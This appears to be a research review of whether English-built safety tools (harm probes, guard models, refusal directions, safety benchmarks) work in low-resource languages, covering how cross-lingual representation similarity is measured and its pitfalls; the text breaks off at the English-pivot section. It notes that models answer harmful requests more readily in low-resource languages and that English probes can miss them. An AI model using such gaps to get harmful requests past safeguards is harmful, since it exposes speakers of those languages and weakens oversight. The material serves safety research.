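# Shared representations across languages in language models, and whether English-built safety tools work in low-resource languages

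## Languages, model layers and safety tools: the background

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that processes and produces text in many languages. The world has more than 7,000 languages, but the text these models learn from covers them very unevenly. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, report that about 90% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is in just twenty languages. Schlaepfer (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, notes that most safety work is also done in English and a handful of other well-supported languages, and that models are more likely to give unsafe answers to harmful requests in languages with little data.

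Safeguards built in English might still work in other languages, because multilingual models tend to form similar internal representations of sentences with the same meaning, whatever language they are in. If the harmfulness of a request is part of that shared meaning, a safeguard that responds to it in English might also respond to it in Yoruba or Tajik without being tuned on either.

### From text to hidden states

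Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 100,000 to 260,000 entries. Character sequences that are common in the tokenizer's training text become single tokens, while rare sequences are split into several shorter ones, down to single bytes for scripts that the vocabulary barely covers.

Tokenizers therefore keep most English words whole but often split words in many other languages. Somide (2026) measured this in *The African Language Tax*, a company preprint, using parallel sentences (translations of each other). With GPT-5's tokenizer, English takes 1.22 tokens per word, Hausa 1.64, Yoruba 2.26 and Amharic 8.97. (The Amharic figure is rough because the rule for counting words fits the Ethiopic script badly.) Script makes a large difference. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource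 Languages* (2026) finds that, among languages with fewer speakers, those in Latin script still need relatively few tokens, while those in other scripts need many more. The tokenizer's vocabulary matters too. Amharic needs 7.36 times as many tokens per word as English with GPT-5's tokenizer, but only 2.47 times as many with that of Gemma 4, a recent Google model.

What happens to the tokens next is the same for nearly all current language models, which share a design called the transformer. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay it out step by step. The model looks up each token in a large table and retrieves a list of numbers, the token's embedding. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. At every layer an attention block computes, for each position in the text, a weighted sum of information from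 that position and the ones before it. This is how the context of a word enters its representation. A feed-forward block then transforms each position separately, with two matrices and a non-linear function between them. Both blocks add their output to what is already there, so *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) can write the whole process as one line per layer:

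hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

Here hₗ is the hidden state after layer l, the list of numbers that represents a piece of text at that point in the model. The terms aₗ and fₗ are the contributions of the attention and feed-forward blocks. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by one more matrix to get a score for every entry in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

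A hidden state is a point in a space that typically has thousands of dimensions, so researchers can measure how close two sentences' hidden states are, or look for a direction along which harmful requests differ from harmless ones. Much of what follows concerns the middle layers, between those that process the input language and those that produce the output language.

The formula has no term for the language. The same embedding table and matrices process Yoruba and English, and only the tokens differ. Developers have a practical reason for building models this way. As Zamir and colleagues point out, a low-resource language has too little text to train a large model from scratch, so developers have to use a model that has already learned from other languages. However, overall performance tends to fall as a model covers more languages.

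Developers mostly do not train models specifically for agreement between languages. In *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the example of Qwen3, a Chinese model family whose developers claim better cross-lingual understanding in their technical report but mention no training objective aimed at it. Philippy, Guo and colleagues describe cross-lingual transfer (when something trained or fitted in one language also works in another) as a by-product of shared parameters and overlapping data that is "neither uniform nor guaranteed". If they are right, whether an English safeguard also works in Tajik depends on how training happened to turn out, so someone has to test it in Tajik.

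### What counts as a low-resource language

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few language-technology tools, however many people speak it. Researchers usually make this exact with the scale that Joshi, Santy and colleagues introduced in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020). For each language, they counted Wikipedia pages to measure unlabelled text, and datasets in two large catalogues, LDC and ELRA, to measure labelled data, which people have annotated for some task. The languages fell into six groups, listed here with the language counts as repeated in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022).

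| Class | Name | Data situation | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Virtually no data of either kind | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
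| 4 | The Underdogs | Much unlabelled text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | The Winners | Dominant online, with heavy investment | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to its resource class. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, lists Yoruba in class 2 with 47 million native speakers and Polish in class 4 with 40 million. Belarusian is in class 3 with 5.1 million, while Tajik is in class 1 with 8.4 million. Joshi and colleagues compare Dutch, which has about 29 million native speakers, with Somali, which has 18 million. When they wrote, Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and Somali had 5,500. Luxembourgish may be the most extreme case. Philippy and colleagues estimate that it has about 400,000 speakers and that Yoruba and Igbo each have 50 to 100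 times as many, yet they find more web text in Luxembourgish than in either.

This scale has no agreed cutoff for "low-resource". *MLAIRE* (2026), a test protocol for multilingual search, counts classes 0 to 2 as low-resource and class 3 as middling. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) puts most low-resource languages in classes 0 to 3. Belarusian, in class 3, is low-resource only under the second definition, and Ivanova studies it as a low-resource language. A claim about "low-resource languages" can therefore rest on Belarusian or on Bashkir, a class 1 language with 1.1 million speakers, and a good result for Belarusian is weak evidence about Bashkir.

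As Zamir and colleagues observe, the scale also predates the current generation of language models, and the amount of web text has changed a lot since. Some of its classifications look odd too. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* gives Slovene, the official language of an EU member state, as an example of class 0. Zamir and colleagues propose sorting languages by the number of words in FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of web text in over 1,000 languages. They call a language low-resource if it has between 5 million and 2 billion words, and "extreme-low-resource" if it has fewer than 5 million. This measure is closer to what a model learns from, but it leaves out labelled data.

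Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, make a more basic criticism, that the label covers several different kinds of lack. They read 150 papers on "low-resource" languages and sorted the reasons given for using the term. Some were socio-political, such as a language's absence from schools and government. Others concerned people and access, such as too few speakers, linguists, researchers or devices. A third group concerned artifacts, which include datasets, dictionaries and software. All of these involved agency, the say that a community has in what gets built for its language. Languages in the same class can also differ greatly. Cherokee and Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, are both in class 1, but Cherokee, which is endangered and has around 2,000 speakers, has better digital support than Kalaallisut, which has about 50,000 speakers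 and the backing of a state.

The complaint matters for safety because each kind of shortage causes a different problem. With too little unlabelled text, a model may never form good hidden states for the language. With too little labelled data, developers have no local examples of harmful requests for training or testing. Where there are few experts, nobody checks whether a translated test still makes sense. Borrowing from English could make up for missing labelled data. Joshi and colleagues saw this promise in 2020, because a model that has learned from unlabelled text in every language needs labelled data in only some of them. Borrowing does not make up for missing unlabelled text, however, and they thought pre-training would only widen the gap for class 0 languages, which have almost nothing to train on.

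### Five kinds of safety tool

"Safety tooling" here covers five quite different things.

Safety training changes the model itself. A developer might pair many harmful requests, such as one for help poisoning someone, with polite refusals, then adjust the weights until the model is likely to refuse similar requests. The pairs need human annotators, and Schlaepfer notes that in low-resource languages, annotated data is even harder to find than plain text.

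A guard model is a separate classifier that screens the text going into or out of a language model. For example, WildGuard is an open-source moderation tool that labels whether a prompt is harmful and whether the response refuses or complies. A chat service could run such a tool on every message and block the ones it flags.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's hidden states. To build one that detects harmful requests, a researcher collects the hidden states h that a few hundred harmful and harmless requests produce at a middle layer, then fits weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is positive for the harmful ones. The probe can then flag a harmful request before the model starts writing its response.

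Safety benchmarks are fixed sets of test prompts. PolyRefuse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2025, consists of harmful and harmless English prompts with machine translations into 13 languages. A model's compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts it answers instead of refusing. Because reading thousands of answers in 14 languages is laborious, researchers use an automated judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. Ivanova uses WildGuard for this as well, so the same program can serve as both a guard and a judge.

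Of these five, only probes act directly on hidden states. Guard models, benchmarks and automated judges act on text. Safety training also uses text, but it changes the model's weights and therefore the hidden states the model computes in every language.

The division is not clean, because guard models and automated judges are usually language models with their own hidden states. An English-trained guard can catch a harmful request in Tajik only if its own layers represent the request much as they represent the English version, regardless of how well the chat model behind it handles Tajik. A benchmark has no hidden states, and whether it works in Tajik depends on the translation and on whether its prompts describe dangers that Tajik speakers face.

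### The argument

The case for relying on English-built tools can now be put as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Multilingual models represent sentences of the same meaning alike, whatever the language.
2. This holds for low-resource languages too.
3. Harm and refusal are among the things that models represent alike across languages.
4. A safety tool fitted in English acts on what the languages share.

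Therefore, English-built safety tools protect speakers of low-resource languages.

Each premise could fail while the ones before it hold. French and German sentences might have closely matching representations in a model that has seen almost no Bashkir. A model might correctly represent the topic of a Bashkir request, such as chemistry, without representing the request as something to refuse. And a tool might rely on something specific to English, such as vocabulary that was common in the harmful half of its training examples.

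A model can represent harm similarly in two languages, yet a probe built in one may still miss harm in the other. Suppose, in an invented example, that a probe raises an alarm when its score is above zero, and that harmful English requests score +2 on average and harmless ones −2. If all Tajik sentences score 3 points lower simply because they are in Tajik, harmful Tajik requests score about −1 and harmless ones about −5. The probe still ranks them in the right order, so in one sense harm looks the same in both languages, but the alarm hardly ever goes off. A developer with a few Tajik examples could fix this by moving the threshold. Without them, the developer might not know that anything was wrong.

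The conclusion could be true even if the argument fails, because English tools can be used without shared representations between English and Tajik. For languages with almost no text, Zamir and colleagues translate the input into English, process it with an English-centred model, and translate the answer back. An English guard model could screen the translation in the same way. This approach depends on the translation system, whose errors carry over into the English model's input, and which also lacks data for the smallest languages.

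## What it means for representations to converge, and how it is measured

The first premise, that multilingual models represent sentences with the same meaning similarly, can mean three things. It can mean that the hidden states of translations lie close together. It can mean that the two languages' hidden states form the same shape, so that a shift or rotation fits one set of points onto the other. Or it can mean that a researcher can replace a hidden state from one language with its counterpart from the other and the model still produces the right output. Researchers use "alignment" and "convergence" for all three.

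Each of these is stronger evidence of shared meaning than the one before. Hidden states can lie close together for reasons unrelated to meaning. Hundreds of sentences are less likely to have the same arrangement in two languages by accident, and a swapped hidden state is even less likely to produce the right output by accident. This order reflects strength of evidence, not geometry, since sets of points that coincide also have the same arrangement.

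### A small example

Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions. A safe English request is at (1,0) and an unsafe one is at (1,2). Their translations into a second language are at (5,0) and (5,2), respectively.

The two languages are not close, since each request is 4 units from its translation while the two English requests are only 2 units apart. But their shapes match exactly, because the second language's points are the English points moved 4 units to the right, and the step from safe to unsafe is (0,2) in both. The coordinates alone don't show whether one language's points could replace the other's, because that depends on what the later layers do with them.

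An English probe that subtracts 1 from the second coordinate gives −1 for the safe request and +1 for the unsafe one. It gives the same scores in the second language because the shift between languages is at right angles to the step from safe to unsafe. A downward shift would lower every score, as in the earlier Tajik example.

A rotation does more damage than a shift. Turning the English points a quarter turn anticlockwise puts the safe request at (0,1) and the unsafe one at (−2,1). The step from safe to unsafe is now (−2,0), and the English probe scores both requests 0. Both changes preserve the shape, but they affect safety tools very differently. An English direction still points the right way after a shift, and at worst a developer has to move a threshold, but after a rotation it may be useless until someone undoes the rotation. This also applies to the refusal direction, which is a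 step of this kind averaged over many requests.

Something like the shift seems to occur in real models. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, compute a centroid for each language, the average hidden state of its sentences at a given layer. They then look for neurons that move hidden states from a language's own region towards a shared one, and hypothesise that this movement is a parallel shift.

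### Cosine similarity

A model computes a hidden state for every token, so a researcher first has to settle on one vector per sentence. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, take the hidden state of the last token, while Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, average over all tokens. The most common way to compare two such vectors x and y is the cosine of the angle between them:

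cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The lengths of the vectors make no difference. The example gives these values:

| English | Second language | Translations? | Distance | Cosine | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | yes | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| unsafe | unsafe | yes | 4.0 | 0.75 | 1 |
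| safe | unsafe | no | 4.5 | 0.93 | −1 |
| unsafe | safe | no | 4.5 | 0.45 | −1 |

The safe pair has a cosine of 1 although its points are 4 units apart. A safe English request and an unsafe request in the other language score 0.93, higher than the 0.75 for the two unsafe requests, which are translations of each other. This happens because all four points lie to the right of the origin. Any component shared by all hidden states raises every cosine, even between unrelated sentences, so a cosine of 0.9 on its own is almost no evidence that representations have converged.

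Wu, Yu and colleagues make this point about high-dimensional spaces in general, and instead test whether a sentence is more similar to its translation than to a random sentence in the other language. At each layer, they subtract the average similarity of non-matching pairs. In the example, translations average 0.87 and non-matching pairs 0.69, so the gap is only 0.18 even though the shapes match perfectly.

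Centring, shown in the last column of the table, is a more thorough remedy. It removes the shift by subtracting each language's average hidden state from those of its sentences before computing the cosine. However, an English probe running on Tajik text receives uncentred hidden states unless someone has collected enough Tajik to estimate the average, so a good score after centring may overstate how well the probe would work in use.

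### Mutual nearest neighbours

The remaining measures of shape compare arrangements of points instead of individual points. Much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of these measures comes from a debate over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that neural networks converge on a common representation of the world as they grow, even if one learns from images and another from text. The critics mostly tested image and language models, so their numbers do not apply directly to pairs of languages, but the formulas are the same.

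For mutual nearest neighbours, a researcher takes n sentences in both languages. For each sentence i, they list the k sentences whose hidden states are nearest in the first language, N_A(i), and do the same in the second, N_B(i). The score is the average overlap between the lists:

m = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

A score of 1 means that every sentence has the same neighbours in both languages. The method compares hidden states only within each language, so rotating either language's hidden states leaves the score unchanged. A high score therefore does not guarantee that a direction found in English will work in the other language.

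Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that unrelated representations have an expected score of k/(n−1) for k neighbours among n items, or about 0.01 when k = 10 and n = 1,024. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) corrects for this by rescaling the score m to (m − κ)/(1 − κ), where κ = k/(n−1), so that the expected chance score is 0 and perfect agreement still scores 1.

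Sample size causes a bigger problem, which this correction does not fix. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared an image model with a language model on pictures and their captions. The score was 0.135 with 1,024 pairs and k = 10, but fell to 0.008 with 15 million items to choose neighbours from. In a small sample, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be the only other vehicle, and the caption's nearest neighbour is then the same item. In a large sample, the image model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. The score stayed stable for two image models compared in the same way, and for the image–text pair when k grew in proportion to the sample.

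Researchers disagree about what the small-sample result means. Gröger and colleagues find that neighbour agreement between image and language models survives a strict correction for chance, and conclude that networks converge on which items are near each other. Koepke and colleagues reply that comparing ten neighbours out of about a thousand items only picks up broad categories, so this "local" agreement is coarse. Studies of languages often have small samples too. Wu, Yu and colleagues, for example, use 5,260 English–Chinese pairs. Translations probably match better than pictures and captions, since a translation keeps most of a sentence's content. But broad agreement would not be enough for a harm detector, which has to separate a question about poisoning someone from one about treating a poisoned child, even though the two share a topic and would probably be neighbours in any language.

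Agreement on neighbours does not imply agreement on distances. Gröger and colleagues find no agreement on distances after their correction, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that agreement weakens most when distances have to match. A probe with a fixed threshold depends on distances, so it could fail even where two languages agree on every neighbour.

### Centred kernel alignment

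Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all the similarities in a sample and not just the nearest ones. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for neural networks. The idea is to make a table of how similar each sentence is to every other sentence in one language, make the same table for the other language, and compare the tables. Let X and Y be centred matrices with one row per sentence, so that row i of Y is the translation of row i of X. In its usual linear form,

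CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Rotating either set of points or rescaling all of it by one factor changes nothing, and the centring removes any shift. Stretching the space unevenly does change the score. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this, because they proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear map gives the same score to all full-rank representations with at least as many dimensions as there are examples. Language models often have thousands of dimensions, so that would be a common situation.

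In the two-request example, CKA is 1, but this is not evidence of convergence. With only two sentences, CKA is 1 for any positions, even if the translations are swapped. The mutual-neighbour score is also 1, because each request has only one possible neighbour.

Larger samples reduce this problem but don't remove it. For two sets of unrelated random numbers, CKA is roughly d/(n + d), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of samples. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 sentences, that gives a score of about 0.8. Real hidden states vary along far fewer directions than they have dimensions, so the true floor is lower, but it still rises with the width of the model. Gröger and colleagues found that correcting for this bias lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with image models from 0.86 to 0.45. With mutual nearest neighbours in place of CKA, the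 correlation stayed near 0.85.

They describe a second way scores can be inflated, which comes from the number of layers. Researchers often compute a score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be higher than a typical one. A study that reports only the best layer for each language runs a smaller version of the same risk, because it chooses from fewer scores.

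CKA also gives most weight to the directions along which hidden states vary most. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) prove that for a large sample, moving one point far enough away brings the CKA between two otherwise identical sets close to zero. In a case more relevant to safety, they consider two groups of points separated by a flat boundary, as a probe might separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Moving one group further away in a direction parallel to the boundary can lower the CKA between the original and altered sets, even though the same probe works equally well on both. An English harm probe could therefore work as well in another language as it does in English, even if the CKA between the two languages is low.

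CKA can also be high when representations differ in ways that matter. Davari and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ding and colleagues in which removing the low-variance directions from hidden states made probes much less accurate but hardly changed CKA. If harmfulness varies along one of those directions, two languages could have a high CKA even though the model represents harm in a usable way in only one of them. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reviewed comparisons of similarity measures and found that no measure consistently did better than the rest.

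### Fitting a rotation

CKA can show that two sets of points have a similar shape, but it does not provide the map from one to the other. A Procrustes rotation does. With X and Y as before, a researcher finds

W* = argmin ‖XW − Y‖, subject to WᵀW = I

The condition on W allows only rotations and reflections, so the map cannot stretch or bend the space to improve the fit. The solution is W* = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY. The researcher then applies W* to sentences not used in the fitting and counts how often the nearest hidden state in the other language belongs to the correct translation.

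Wu, Conneau and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 across layers between CKA and this kind of retrieval, measured after the rotation. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026), which compares separately trained monolingual models, also reports retrieval without the rotation. Retrieval found the correct translation 0.2% of the time with the unrotated hidden states and 88.7% of the time with the rotated ones, but CKA was 0.713 in both cases. A reader therefore can't tell from CKA alone whether an English tool could work as it stands or would fail completely.

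A good fit is weaker evidence of convergence when the map is more flexible, because a flexible enough map can make almost anything fit. Greater flexibility also may not improve retrieval. When Zhou and colleagues allowed stretching as well as rotation, the average squared error fell from 0.689 to 0.439, but retrieval dropped to 81.4%. They suggest that stretching distorts the angles that retrieval depends on.

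Fitting even a plain rotation requires parallel sentences, which can be hard to get for a low-resource language. Zhou and colleagues used about 5,000 per language pair, four-fifths of them for fitting. A developer who has several thousand good translations into Bashkir can probably also get some harmful requests translated and test the English tool directly. A rotation may not be needed within one multilingual model. Wu, Yu and colleagues stress that their comparisons use none, so their result is closer to what an off-the-shelf English probe requires.

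### Shuffled pairs as a baseline

Researchers can address several of these artefacts by shuffling the translations, so that each English sentence is paired with the wrong one, and computing the score again. Shuffling breaks the link between each sentence and its translation but leaves the model, the sentences and the number of dimensions unchanged, so whatever score remains cannot come from matching meanings. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, shuffled pairs still had an average CKA of 0.17 on one standard set of translations.

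Gröger and colleagues turn this into a general correction. They shuffle 200 times and take a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

s_cal = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

This correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose one language has a raw score of 0.70 with τ = 0.60, and another has 0.50 with τ = 0.20. The corrected scores are 0.25 and 0.38, so the second language matches English better despite its lower raw score. If a study reports the best score from many layers, the researcher has to shuffle all layers in the same way and take the best shuffled score each time. Correcting each layer separately and then picking the highest score doesn't remove the inflation.

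Shuffling corrects well for inflation from width and depth, and for the common component that raises all cosines, but it does little about the other problems. CKA still depends mostly on a few strong directions. Neighbour scores still fall in larger samples, and Koepke and colleagues note that correcting for chance does not affect this decline.

Scoring higher than shuffled pairs shows only that the languages have something in common. A sentence and its translation share a topic, usually have similar lengths, and often share numbers and names, such as "Paris" or "DNA". All of these raise the score of true pairs above that of shuffled ones, even if the model doesn't represent the full meaning. A stricter test would shuffle only among sentences of similar length and topic. For safety, the most informative wrong partner for a harmful request would be a harmless request on the same subject.

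### Reading hidden states through the vocabulary

The logit lens gives a more direct view of what a hidden state contains. It takes the model's final step, in which the output matrix O and the softmax function turn a hidden state into token probabilities, and applies it to an earlier layer ℓ:

p(token | h_ℓ) = softmax(O h_ℓ)

When a model reads a Chinese sentence, a researcher can check whether a middle layer gives more probability to the next Chinese word or to its English equivalent. This method has produced much of the evidence for the English pivot, the idea that shared representations are closer to English than to other languages.

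The lens can only return entries from the vocabulary, one token at a time. It therefore suits simple words better than a property such as harmfulness, which may have no token of its own, and it is harder to use for languages whose words the tokenizer splits into many pieces. It can also miss a representation that languages do share. Wu, Yu and colleagues mostly found symbols with no clear meaning in the middle layers of BLOOM, a multilingual model trained on a relatively balanced mix of languages, yet translations were still more similar there than unrelated sentences. When the lens does return English words, it shows that the hidden state is near those words' output vectors, but not that the model uses English to work out its answer.

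### Activation patching

All the methods so far leave the model's computation unchanged, so they can find a match in features that later layers never use, or a mismatch that doesn't affect the output. Davari and colleagues point out that a shift in a representation doesn't change the next layer's output if the shift is at right angles to that layer's weights. Activation patching directly tests whether the model uses a representation, by replacing a hidden state during a run and observing how the output changes.

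Zhou and colleagues apply it to capital cities. They run an English model on a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and store the hidden state at the last token of the country's name. They then run a German model on a prompt about a different country and replace its hidden state at the country's name with the English one, rotated by a W fitted earlier on parallel sentences. If the German model becomes more likely to answer "Paris", the English hidden state has transferred the fact to the German model. They make the replacement at a run of layers up to the last, because later computation tends to suppress a change at a single layer.

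Any disturbance changes the output somehow, so the test needs controls. One control inserts random vectors with the same mean and spread as real hidden states, which should raise the probability of "Paris" about half the time. Another inserts the English hidden state without the rotation. The upper limit comes from inserting the hidden state from the German model's own prompt about France, since a transfer between languages can hardly do better than one within German.

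Patching is a stricter test than measuring similarity because the later layers must be able to process the inserted vector, and the vector must carry the right content. A related method, model stitching, connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and tests whether the combined network still performs its task. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) reports that scores from a version of CKA can differ considerably from stitching results.

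Patching also has weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues count a success whenever the probability of the first token of "Paris" rises, even if the model would still give another answer. For each language, they also select the starting layer at which the method works best, a mild form of the selection that Gröger and colleagues warn about. Most importantly, a successful patch is evidence only about the content it moved. Knowledge of capital cities could transfer between English and Tajik even if whatever makes the model refuse does not. To test whether refusal transfers, a researcher would have to insert the hidden state from a harmful English request while the model processes a harmless Tajik one, and check whether the model refuses.

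## Evidence that multilingual models share meaning in their middle layers

Most of these measures show the same pattern in multilingual models. In the early layers, hidden states depend heavily on the input language. In the middle layers, translations have clearly more similar hidden states than unrelated sentences do. Representations converge across languages only up to this point, and in the last layers they diverge again.

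The separation at the end is expected, because a model has to continue an English sentence with an English word and a Chinese sentence with a Chinese word. The final step turns each hidden state into token scores with one fixed matrix, so identical hidden states would produce the same next word in both languages.

### The three phases

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2, a family of models from Meta whose training text was 89.7% English. They wrote prompts with one obvious next word. In the translation task, the prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, and the model has to translate a fifth, such as "fleur" (flower). The other tasks were to repeat a word and to fill a gap in a sentence. For Chinese, they used 139 words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so they could use the logit lens to compare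 the probability of the correct Chinese word with that of its English equivalent at every layer.

Neither word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers on the translation and gap-filling tasks. English then rose sharply and declined, and Chinese overtook it near the end. Wendler and colleagues describe three phases for translation into Chinese in the largest version, which has 70 billion weights and 80 layers:

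| Layers | Spread of the token probabilities (entropy) | Alignment with the tokens' output vectors | More probable word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | Neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

An entropy of 14 bits is close to the maximum of 15 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the lens gives almost no information about the first phase. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model is still assembling words from tokens in this phase. The high entropy doesn't show that the early layers are specific to a language.

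Tezuka and Inoue provide better evidence about the early layers. They ran the same 1,000 questions in English, Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian through three 32-layer models (LLaMA3-8B, Aya Expanse 8B and Mistral-7B). When they projected the hidden states onto two dimensions, the languages started in separate regions, moved towards a shared region in the middle layers and separated again at the end. Each language's neighbour agreement with English, using five neighbours per sentence, also peaked in the middle. However, Dutch and Italian were close to English in every layer, while Japanese and Korean never fully merged with it.

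Similarity between languages can fall steeply near the output. *LinguaMap* (2026) reports cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.99 between languages in the middle layers of BLOOM, a multilingual model with a fairly balanced training mix. In the late layers, the figure drops to 0.36 between English and Arabic and 0.42 between English and Hindi. High cosines alone are weak evidence of shared meaning, but the drop does show that the languages' representations become less similar. A probe trained on English is therefore more likely to work in another language if it reads a middle layer rather than one of the last.

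### Whether the similarity reflects meaning

Wu, Yu and colleagues compared the representations of English sentences and their Chinese translations in Llama-2, Llama-3, BLOOM and Baichuan-2 (trained mostly on Chinese). In all four models, translations had more similar representations than non-matching pairs, and the gap was largest in the middle layers.

Translations also share topics and names, which could explain some of that gap. Wu, Yu and colleagues ran a test that rules this out, but only within English. They matched sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with formulas representing who did what to whom. They swapped the two names in each formula, which changes the meaning but keeps the same words. Across 2,233 sentences, the sentences' hidden states were still closer to those of the correct formula than to those of the swapped one, although BLOOM did little better than chance.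 So some models' middle layers represent more than which words a sentence contains. Swapping the roles in a Chinese translation would test whether the same is true between languages.

*On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) trained Finnish–English models with different amounts of parallel data to test whether models learn shared meaning from translations. The share of neurons that responded to both languages alike peaked at close to 60% in layers 14 and 15, with no significant difference between the models. This is mildly encouraging for languages with few translations, though Finnish has far more untranslated text than most of them.

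Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines individual concepts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The researchers trained a second, simpler network to break the model's activity into features, patterns that ideally each correspond to one concept. They asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each time, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active and triggered a feature for largeness, which the model then turned into a word in the language of the question.

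The researchers also tested how general this is, using paragraphs on many topics and their translations. For each pair, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If each version activated 300 features and 200 of these were the same, the overlap would be 200/400, or 0.5. Overlap was higher in the middle of the model than at either end. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of features between languages that a smaller model does, and concluded that sharing increases with scale. If so, safety tools built in English might transfer better to other languages in larger models. But the comparison covers only two models, which may differ in more than size.

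### Changing the hidden states

All these results could come from a model that forms similar hidden states across languages but doesn't use the similarity. To test this, Wu, Yu and colleagues subtracted Llama-3's hidden state for "Bad" from its hidden state for "Good" at an intermediate layer. They scaled the difference and added it to the hidden states at the same layer while the model continued a Spanish or Chinese text. They then repeated the procedure with Spanish or Chinese words instead of the English ones.

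Across 1,000 text openings in each language, the English words changed the sentiment of the continuation about as effectively as words from the text's own language. The continuations also stayed on topic. Steering with the English words lowered their relevance scores by at most 0.005, from 0.86 for Spanish and 0.87 for Chinese. A safety developer would want to use a refusal direction, which is also a difference between hidden states, in much the same way, and the steering worked without first fitting a rotation. However, sentiment is a much simpler property than harmfulness, and all three languages have plenty of training text.

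In a similar test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in whichever of the three languages the question used. The researchers had to set the new features to about six times their normal strength, so the features they had found were probably only part of the mechanism.

Tezuka and Inoue tried instead to block the move into the shared region. For each language, they ranked neurons in layers 1 to 20 by how far each moved hidden states towards the midpoint between that language and English. They then switched off the top 1,000, about 0.2% of all neurons. This left the hidden states of translations hardly more similar than those of non-matching sentences, particularly for Japanese and Korean. Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

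The model's answers also got worse. The next table shows LLaMA3-8B's scores on questions it had originally answered reasonably well. The score measures word overlap with the correct answer, and 1 is a perfect match.

| | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Change without the selected neurons | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.41 | −0.49 |
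| Change without random neurons | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

Tezuka and Inoue conclude that these neurons are essential for answering. That seems right for Dutch and Italian, which lost the most when the move was blocked, but Korean lost almost nothing. This is unexpected because Dutch and Italian start out close to English and Korean starts far away, so blocking the move should hurt Dutch and Italian least. The neurons selected for Dutch and Italian may do general work that the model needs in any language, since they respond only weakly to which language the text is in and the two languages' sets overlap heavily. In that case, much of the damage has little to do with the shared region. The small loss for Korean might also mean that the model answers Korean questions partly in some other way.

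### What English words in the middle layers show

The English pivot hypothesis concerns where the shared region lies. Its strong form is that a model translates its input into English, works out an answer in English and translates the answer back. The Llama-2 results seem at first to fit this account, since "flower" becomes probable before its Chinese equivalent does.

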